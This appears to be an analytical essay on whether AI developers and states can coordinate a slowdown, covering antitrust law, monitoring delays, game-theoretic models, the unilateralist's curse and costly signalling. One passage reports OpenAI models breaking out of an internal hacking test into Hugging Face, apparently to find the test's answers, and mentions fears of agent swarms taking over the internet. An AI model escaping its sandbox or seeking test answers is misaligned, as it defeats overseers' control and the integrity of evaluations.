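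The companies' positions moved closer on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to TheWrap, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said they agreed with Amodei. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is a much weaker commitment than signing a pledge to do so once enough rivals have signed.

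Later that month, six companies signed a joint commitment at the White House. Its four points cover internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. None requires a pause or depends on how many companies sign. One signatory was Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, so a count of six would have overstated how many frontier developers had joined. Chinese state media objected that a safety framework without China was "not quite global".

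A joint pledge could also break American competition law. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction of output, which the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. If a court decides that restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification is unlikely to succeed as a defense. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own development schedules face less legal risk. A participation trigger may add to a pledge's risk, because a company whose pause starts only when its rivals sign would struggle to claim that it decided independently.

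Altman said in July that any slowdown must not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. In September he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This holds for measures a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would require government support, which might include mediation or antitrust waivers.

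## Secrecy, monitoring and the time left to respond

A pledge that enough developers sign can still fail if one of them keeps training in secret. The others have to find out while a response can still make a difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify limits on strategic nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

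Goodwill does little to solve the problem of secrecy, because even a company that would never cheat has to consider whether it could detect a rival that did. If a secret program needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead and its rivals need 2 months to restart their own work, the rivals have to discover it within 10 months.

### How long an advance can stay hidden

In the basic version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay, because AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Each new model stays internal for a fixed lag, L, during which it earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

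Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival can't see the breach until a time L later, when the cheat releases a model better than pacing would allow. The rival then starts racing, but its faster models also take L to come out. During that time, the cheat's products improve at full speed while the rival's still improve at the paced speed. The cheat also permanently keeps a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress.

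With the earlier parameters (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5) and a constant hazard rate of 0.7, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm. The formula for the value of cheating becomes

B(L) = 0.455 − 0.084 × e^(−2.2L).

With no lag, the payoff from cheating is 0.370, the same as from a joint race. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.455, the payoff from racing forever past a rival that never reacts. It reaches 0.400, the payoff from joint pacing, at a lag of about 0.20, so joint pacing is an equilibrium only up to that point. At that lag, the cheat's permanent lead lets it earn about 34% more than its rival. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because the cheat races alone for longer and enters the eventual race further ahead.

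If one unit of time is ten years, the limit is about two years and the hazard is 7% a year. If everything in the model happens five times as fast, the limit falls to under five months. Monitoring that is fast enough for a slow-moving industry can therefore be far too slow for AI.

The limit also depends on the danger.

| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which joint pacing is an equilibrium |
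|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard rate of 1, a firm gains nothing by racing past a rival that never finds out, because the added risk cancels the extra profit (T equals R). Above that rate, the firm loses. In both cases, there is no temptation for monitoring to deter. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the danger is high, so firms can still race if they expect each other to.

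Greater danger also lengthens the tolerable delay in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm has to discover that its rival has stopped rather than cheated. In the earlier example, which had a hazard rate of 1, racing until disaster became an equilibrium once the average delay exceeded 15 units of time. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, that limit falls to 7 if the hazard rate is 0.6.

The assumption that internal models are harmless is doubtful. If a model could cause a disaster before its release, a developer that broke the pause would be in danger sooner, which would make cheating less attractive. But everyone else would also be in danger before they knew of the breach. Whether or not internal models are harmless, an outside evaluator who sees models before release would shorten the delay in detecting a breach.

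### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the tolerable lag stays the same however long the firms have been pacing. Gan considers two states, a leader and a follower six months behind, and argues that the time available to respond gets shorter every month during a full pause.

In Gan's example, if the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, and diffusion fades as the gap closes. So if both have agreed to pause and the follower cheats, the leader has up to 12 months to notice and restart.

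But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Their computing power doubles every six months, though diminishing returns mean that research capacity doubles only every year. A secret program that starts one year into the pause has more computing power to close the same gap, so it needs only 8.6 months. One that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

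Gan then calculates when the two countries would still pay for enough monitoring. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Monitoring discovers a secret advance at a rate of m per month and costs each country 27m. If the discovery comes in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff, P. If it comes too late, the cheat gets T.

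A country complies if its payoff from complying, 2.5, is at least its expected payoff from cheating. A cheater gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it is not, so the chance of being caught in time must be at least about 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). With a 12-month window, a discovery rate of 0.032 a month is enough. Monitoring at that rate reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. A shorter window requires more monitoring for the same chance of discovery.

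| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Discovery rate needed per month | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 neither will pay for monitoring. The latest point at which both will pay is month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth to them.

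Even before month 18.9, the example offers little security. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of secret advances within a 12-month window, each country would need to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing. The agreement relies on making cheating unprofitable on average, which may not reassure a government that fears a rival cheating successfully even once.

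### How to extend the agreement

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. Gan's planned pause lasts 36 months, so after that date the pause would end before a secret program could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Slow decisions also shorten cooperation, which lasts only to month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart after discovering a breach.

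The countries can also agree to match each other's safety research. In the example, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learns as fast as the leader while both comply, the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause is 32% lower in Gan's simulation. Including that reduction in the game raises the payoff from a joint pause from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation lasts to month 25.5.

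A more direct remedy would be to limit the growth of computing power. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because research capacity grows, so a freeze on new chips would stop it shrinking. The countries would then have to verify the freeze as well as the pause.

### How far to trust the dates

These dates are illustrative. Gan takes the follower's six-month lag, its 12-month catch-up time and the speed of AI progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He says the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

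The dates also change a great deal with the assumed risks. The game uses lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario it is based on. With the scenario's own figures, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after a breach, as in the game of chicken, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. In a safer scenario, where unrestrained development carries a 25% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the pause is worth so much less that the countries stop paying for monitoring after month 0.1.

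High risk therefore has different effects in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced firm creates danger, so a firm that responds to a rival's cheating adds no danger while it is catching up. In Gan's model, each country's program adds its own risk, which can make retaliation too dangerous to threaten.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In his example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, for instance in a military confrontation.

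Companies may have even less time to respond, because the leading developers are more alike than the countries in Gan's main example. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which rules out an agreement at the original monitoring cost but not if that cost is halved.

If two rivals are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. When a cheat needs the equivalent of 12 months' normal progress to win, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. When it needs only six months' worth, cooperation never starts. A single regulator could inspect all the companies in one country, which might make monitoring them much cheaper than monitoring states.

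### Oversight at home and the approach of AGI

Countries in Gan's model can buy monitoring whenever they want it, but in Sytsma and Moon's model, from RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), states must first build the means to monitor. In the first stage, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, choosing in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

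A government that does not know what its own companies are training cannot prove to a rival that they have stopped. RAND therefore recommends treating registries of computing power, licenses, facility audits and incident reports as part of national security. A company likewise needs reliable records of its own training runs before it can show anyone that it has paused.

Whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that finds transparency more costly, so the other state may benefit from helping to pay for its rival's oversight. A state that expects its rival to remain opaque also has less reason to open up its own industry, and both can end up unable to verify a pause that both would prefer.

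In the RAND model, fear of catastrophe partly deters a state that expects to share the damage. It does not deter a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first, so detection is still necessary.

Verification becomes less useful as AGI seems closer, because less time is left to punish cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gains 4.4 for each undetected round and loses 2 for each round of retaliation. Ignoring discounting, a cheater who goes undetected for one round loses overall only if more than 2.2 rounds follow. If detection takes two rounds, more than 4.4 must follow. Inspectors who are as good as before can therefore stop deterring cheating once both sides expect AGI sooner.

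RAND proposes tying what happens after AGI to how states behaved before it. For example, a state that cheated might lose its share of the economic benefits. But if cheating had given it a decisive advantage, it might refuse to accept the penalty. This is presumably why RAND advises developing such arrangements early, while the threat of detection and punishment can still reinforce them.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

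*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to finish sooner. In this model, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another, which seems to count against monitoring.

In a small example, two teams each have a skill level drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the higher score, which is its skill level minus its safety level, wins, and the chance that its system avoids disaster equals its safety level. Each team values only winning without a disaster.

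If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%. If one team raised its level to 0.51, its victory would be 2% more likely to be safe, but it would also be 2% less likely to win (49% instead of 50%).

When both skill levels are public, the weaker team is willing to cut its safety to zero if that would let it win. The stronger team can therefore set its safety only as high as its lead. With a lead of 0.8 the risk is 20%, but with a lead of 0.1 it is 90%. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67%. It is also 67% if each team knows only its own skill.

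*AI race*, a wiki page on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that in the original result, risk rises when teams move from no information to either private or public information. It also warns that if teams come to believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for them to trust one another.

Public knowledge of capabilities does not always make a race more dangerous, because a team that learns it has a large lead can put more effort into safety. The effect depends largely on how decisive a small lead is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, focuses on this question and compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public.

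Suppose the two teams in the example know they are equally skilled, but a small lead does not guarantee a win. If a lead of 0.01 adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it adds five points, each chooses 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. News that a race is close is therefore most harmful when a narrow victory brings most of the prize.

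*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. A developer that learns it is behind may also take greater risks.

### Knowledge of capability and knowledge of compliance

These findings are compatible with the case for monitoring because they concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not of whether rivals have kept a promise to pause. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but no team has promised to pause, so there is no breach to discover. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, Armstrong and colleagues' model is also static, meaning each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. Information in that model can only change how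 hard a team races.

A pause requires developers to know whether their rivals have done what they promised. This knowledge deters cheating because the others can still react. An inspector could check a company's training runs against an agreed limit without revealing how good its best model is. RAND recommends confidential computing and trusted hardware to help verify compliance without exposing sensitive information.

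Keeping the two apart would also make inspections easier to accept. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify it can threaten a country's security. His model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so it may understate the drawbacks of monitoring. Companies have a similar worry about trade secrets.

Whether inspections reveal only compliance or also each team's skill matters if the pause fails, too. Suppose a complete pause removes the risk, while a failed one leads to the race in the two-team example. The risk in that race is 50% if neither team knows anyone's skill and 67% on average if inspections have made both teams' skill public. Inspections that reveal everything therefore reduce the overall danger only if they make failure at least a quarter less likely. Inspections that reveal only compliance leave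 the risk after a failure at 50%, so they reduce the overall danger if they make failure any less likely.

In practice the two kinds of knowledge overlap. To know how quickly it must discover a breach, a developer needs some idea of how far behind its rival is and how much computing power the rival has. A shared inspector could hold this information and tell the developers only how often inspections are needed. In Gan's example, the inspector would have to inspect more often as the pause went on, even if every inspection found both sides had complied.

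## Different beliefs about risk and the unilateralist's curse

Inspectors can find out whether a rival has stopped training, but not whether it thinks stopping is necessary. Two companies with the same technology and customers may still face different payoffs if they disagree about the danger.

Suppose one firm believes that racing alone carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and racing together 50%, while its rival puts these risks at 10% and 20%. The payoff formula used earlier then gives:

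| Firm | T | R | P | S | Game, by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 9.6 | 10 | 5 | 2.4 | Assurance game |
| Less worried | 14.4 | 10 | 8 | 3.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The less worried firm races whatever its rival does. The worried firm would prefer to pause if its rival did, but it knows the rival will race, so it compares 5 with 2.4 and races too. An outsider who saw only their behavior could not tell which firm was worried.

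Even two worried firms can end up racing. Each will pause only if it is about 87% sure that the other will too, so both keep racing if each sees a 15% chance that the other is less worried.

### When an exchange of promises suits both

The two firms can both gain from an enforceable agreement even if they disagree about the danger. A joint pause is worth 10 to each. By its own estimate, the less worried firm gets 8 from a joint race, so it gains 2 by signing, while the worried firm gains 5. Only the less worried firm needs to face a penalty for cheating, which must exceed 4.4, because the worried firm prefers to pause once its rival has.

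The agreement no longer suits a firm that expects to win much more than an equal share. If both firms race and nothing goes wrong, they gain 20 in total, or 10 each. At a 20% risk, a firm prefers to race if it expects more than 62.5% of that total. If both firms expect 65%, both refuse to sign, although they can't both be right. At a 50% risk, a firm would refuse only if it expected the entire 20.

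A firm that sees almost no risk also has little reason to sign. At a 1% risk, it gains only 0.1 from a joint pause, and the cost of inspections could easily exceed that.

A firm may also refuse because its rival is too worried. If the rival thinks the risks are 40% and 80%, it will pause whatever the other firm does. The less worried firm can then get 14.4 by racing while the rival pauses, so it has no reason to accept 10 from a joint pause. To get anything in exchange for its promise, a firm has to be worried enough to want a joint pause, but not so worried that it would pause anyway.

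### The unilateralist's curse

With more than two developers, the most optimistic one can decide the outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. One of its examples is geoengineering. If twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfates, and nineteen decide against it, the twentieth can still go ahead.

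In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone. None of them knows its true value, so each relies on an estimate with an independent random error. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose continuing to develop AI is unsafe, and each of five firms independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one continues is about 67%. With two firms it is 36%, and with three it is about 49%. The count should include only firms that could reach the dangerous level of capability during the pause.

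Although no agent in the model is selfish or biased toward optimism, the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize's value. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most optimistic of five agents overestimates by about 1.16 standard deviations on average, even though the average estimate is correct.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to speed. Suppose five developers each go as fast as they think safe, and their speeds are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.54, but the frontier soon moves at 0.9. Competition can make this worse, because the slower developers may speed up to keep their customers. By contrast, the cautious agents in the model by Bostrom and colleagues do not act.

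The 67% figure assumes that the firms make mistakes independently, but real developers use similar methods and may rely on the same outside testers. If all five always reach the same verdict, the chance that at least one wrongly continues is only 20%. If they reach a common verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, it is 44%. But shared mistakes are harder to correct, because no firm objects.

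### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing, and that the information itself may be dangerous to share. AI developers would also have to reveal test results they regard as trade secrets.

Agents can also correct their own estimates without communicating. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than its estimate because winning would suggest that the estimate was too high. A developer can likewise ask what it should believe if it were the only one that thinks continuing is safe. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They find that each agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, and 1 when there are four.

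Suppose four developers estimate the value of continuing with independent, normally distributed errors, and continuing is harmful enough that each would wrongly continue 20% of the time if it acted on any positive estimate. The chance that at least one continues is then 59%. If each continued only when its estimate exceeded one standard deviation of the error, that chance would fall to about 12%. Under the same rule, if continuing were instead as beneficial as it is harmful here, at least one developer would still continue about 90% of the time.

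A rival's decision to stop can also be evidence that continuing is unsafe. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that continuing is safe, and every firm's judgment is right 80% of the time. If the developer judges continuing safe but four rivals independently judge it unsafe and stop, the chance that it is safe falls to about 1.5%. If the four rivals relied on one shared test, the chance falls only to 50%. A rival's decision to keep racing is much weaker evidence of safety, since a worried firm may race only because others do.

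Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues note that even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, though they prefer existing laws or a majority vote. If no vote is possible, each agent can still hold back unless it thinks a majority would approve. The closest precedent for an AI pause among their examples is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

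### Who can continue and who can stop

A joint pause needs every developer, so any one of them can spoil it by continuing. Bostrom and colleagues treat the power to spoil a joint effort as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, but had to stay because one giantess refused.

The table shows how much the outcome depends on the decision rule. In it, each of five firms has an independent 20% chance of judging wrongly, both when continuing is safe and when it is unsafe.

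| Rule | Chance that development continues when it is unsafe | Chance of a joint pause when continuing is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm may continue | 67% | 0.03% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| Any firm may stop all five | 0.03% | 67% |

The first row describes the present situation. The firms will almost never all pause by mistake, but they will often fail to pause when they should. The third row resembles the 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing, in which a failed test at one developer stops the others as well. If a developer's own opinion were enough to trigger that pause, the most pessimistic firm would decide when all of them paused. Using a test that all the developers had accepted beforehand would make the decision depend less on opinion.

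A majority vote does well here only because the firms' mistakes are independent. If they reach a common verdict half the time, the majority is wrong 13% of the time instead of 6%. If they always agree, it is wrong 20% of the time.

A single company's pause is not an example of the unilateralist's curse, because it doesn't stop anyone else from continuing development. If the company has overestimated the danger, it bears most of the loss itself.

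Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often keep the problem under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and cites future AI as combining all three. Rare disasters leave little data, so people rely on theoretical models and their estimates vary more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, since even developers that try to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe.

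### Objections

The curse is a reason to distrust the most optimistic developer's estimate, but it isn't evidence that continuing is dangerous, and that developer may be right. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but a developer with better safety methods may correctly judge that it can continue safely even if its rivals can't.

Deference can also entrench mistakes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, who did good by defying those around them, and argues that society already discourages dissent enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history. They add that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority in the past.

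That reply makes the curse look more serious for AI, where investors and competition already push developers to continue. But it also means a developer that defers to its rivals' behavior today will keep racing. A vote among developers might not help much, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build are less likely to run an AI company. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

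A more basic objection is that developers may race because of what they want, regardless of their beliefs about risk. The unilateralist's curse applies when everyone is trying to serve the common good. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states can both recognize that their race will probably end in ruin and still prefer racing to letting the other win. If incentives are the main cause, sharing evidence won't stop the race, but an enforceable agreement might.

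Better evidence would still help in the two-firm example. If the less worried firm came to believe the risks were 40% and 50%, neither firm would need a penalty to keep its promise.

### What developers said in 2026

Public statements about AI in 2026 ranged from near certainty of safety to an expectation of disaster. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). Two weeks later, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified. After hearing them, the council's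 speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a cataclysm.

The leaders of AI developers disagreed more about the remedy than these extremes suggest. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company already had enough reason to develop its models safely. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he cited legal liability and customers' distrust of misaligned systems, and that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking its rivals to wait.

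In the model's terms, Zuckerberg's claim is that a company does best by being careful whatever its rivals do. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for a rare catastrophe that gives no warning and leaves the company unable to pay for the damage.

A company may not have a single view, either. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July statement and wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that "the problem statement is real", but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Other signatories also had doubts about the remedy. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what the tools for pacing should look like and hoped they would not become excessive.

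People who take the risks seriously also disagree about how long a slowdown should last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He rejected the idea, which the payoff formula uses, that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He also called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

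The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. His group used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the estimate slightly too low.

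Critics questioned whether any of these statements reflected real beliefs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Huang suggested that some companies wanted relief from legal liability, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Huang has a financial interest of his own, since his company sells AI chips.

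### Whether incident reports narrowed the gap

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. Reports of the attack gave every developer the same new evidence, which should bring their risk estimates closer together if those estimates differ mainly because developers lack information.

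Amodei said the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors had convinced him to call for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used similar words in October.

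The leaders' agreement with Amodei is weak evidence that opinions converged, because some of them had been worried for years. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Elon Musk supported the call for a six-month pause in 2023. Amodei's own change of opinion is clearer, since he had thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

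Zuckerberg and Huang still rejected a coordinated slowdown after the reports came out. In October, Zuckerberg said that Meta had reached the frontier and repeated that safety should be left to each company, according to Reuters' *Les leaders du secteur technologique et les gouvernements divisés*.

A developer that blames a rival's accident on carelessness has little reason to raise its estimate of the risk from its own models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes Amodei's warning that it is "very tempting to attack your competitor" after an incident. Amodei urged companies to examine their own records instead, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

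## Restraint as a signal of a developer's intentions

Two worried developers may keep racing because neither can tell that the other is worried. Either could say it was worried, but so could a developer that saw no danger. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can credibly convey information when a statement can't. In his model, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. If education is harder for less productive people, employers can look for a level that only productive people find worth reaching. They can then infer ability from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful.

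In economics, a developer's type is a characteristic its rivals cannot observe, such as whether it is careful or reckless. A costly signal is an action that reveals type because it lowers one type's payoff more than another's. Suppose either type gains 5 if its rival believes it is careful. A three-month pause lowers a careful developer's payoff by 3 and a reckless one's by 8, because the careful one puts less value on a risky lead and would have spent some of that time on safety work anyway. Only a careful developer gains overall by pausing, so a rival that sees a pause can conclude that the developer is careful.

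The pause has to be long enough to deter a reckless developer, but short enough to be worthwhile for a careful one. If these three-month costs build up at a steady rate, a pause of less than about 1.9 months would cost a reckless developer less than the 5 it gains, so it would pause too. A pause of more than five months would cost even a careful developer more than it gains.

A pause reveals nothing about a developer's intentions if every developer loses little by pausing. A developer that is far behind, or too short of computing power to start its next training run, might lose only 1 by pausing, whatever its type, and its rival may not know this. Suppose half of all developers are careful and all of them pause, while 20% of the reckless ones would lose little by pausing and also pause. Then 83% of the developers that pause are careful. In the earlier assurance game, a company had to be about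 87% sure that its rival was careful before pausing, so seeing the rival pause would not quite be enough. It would be enough if fewer than about 15% of reckless developers could pause with so little loss. A developer that wants its pause to reassure rivals therefore has a reason to show that it could have kept racing.

Signals can also be wasteful. If 90% of developers are careful, a rival has enough confidence without any signal. But if rivals treat a failure to pause as a sign of recklessness, a careful developer still has to give up 3 by pausing to keep their trust.

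### What an announcement can add

Cheap talk means statements that do not bind the speaker or directly affect its payoff. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that such statements may carry no information even when both players would benefit from an agreement. His argument applies whenever a speaker wants the listener to cooperate regardless of what the speaker plans to do.

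The assurance game with payoffs of 9.6, 10, 5 and 2.4 meets this condition, because a developer gains from its rival's pause whether it plans to pause too (10 instead of 2.4) or to race (9.6 instead of 5). It would say "I will pause" in either case, so the rival learns nothing from the statement. The same is true of all four games the payoff formula can produce. As long as a second racer does not make the race safer, T is at least 1.6 times P, so a developer that plans to race always wants its rival to pause.

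In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but still expected talk to help players cooperate in a stag hunt. They called a statement self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. "I will pause" is not self-signaling, but it is self-committing in the assurance game, where the promise to pause is credible.

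Aumann's argument is stronger if the developer has already decided to race when it speaks, while the reply is stronger if it decides afterward. Experiments on communication can help show which view better describes people. In this example, however, the speaker wants to keep its word only if it is at least about 87% sure that its rival will believe it and pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise isn't credible and is not even self-committing.

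Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure its adversaries, describe private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk too. They still see some value in such assurances, because officials who keep stressing the same aims give a little evidence of what those aims are. Regular contact can also show that the aims have not changed.

### Reassurance in steps

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book, both by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, examine how states that distrust each other can build trust through risky gestures. To work, a gesture must be small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it but large enough that an untrustworthy one would not. Kydd interprets the end of the Cold War as an example. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and announced large unilateral troop cuts the following year.

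The same idea applies to two developers that split a pause into two stages and race in the second if either raced in the first. A careful developer has the assurance payoffs above, while a reckless one has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 14.4, 10, 8 and 3.6. If the first stage covers 10% of the pause, a reckless developer will pretend to be careful, because it gives up only 0.44 by pausing and can then gain 5.76 by racing while its rival keeps pausing. If the first stage covers 60%, it would give up 2.64 by pretending and gain at most 2.56, so it races immediately and reveals that it is reckless.

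With a first stage of 60%, a careful developer needs to be only about 41% sure, instead of 87%, that its rival is careful before it starts pausing. If it is wrong, it finds out before the second stage and loses 1.56 instead of 2.6. Schelling's tiny steps limit the loss even more, but they reveal less. A reckless developer can match the early ones and cheat later, so the steps have to escalate.

### Which costs are convincing

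*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies a theory of costly signals to AI. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released a similar product. The paper takes its four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek, as Patell and Guest do. The examples in the table apply them to developers.

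| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A delayed training run |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A long-term contract to pay for safety staff |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some or all of it by keeping its promise | A deposit that it forfeits by racing |

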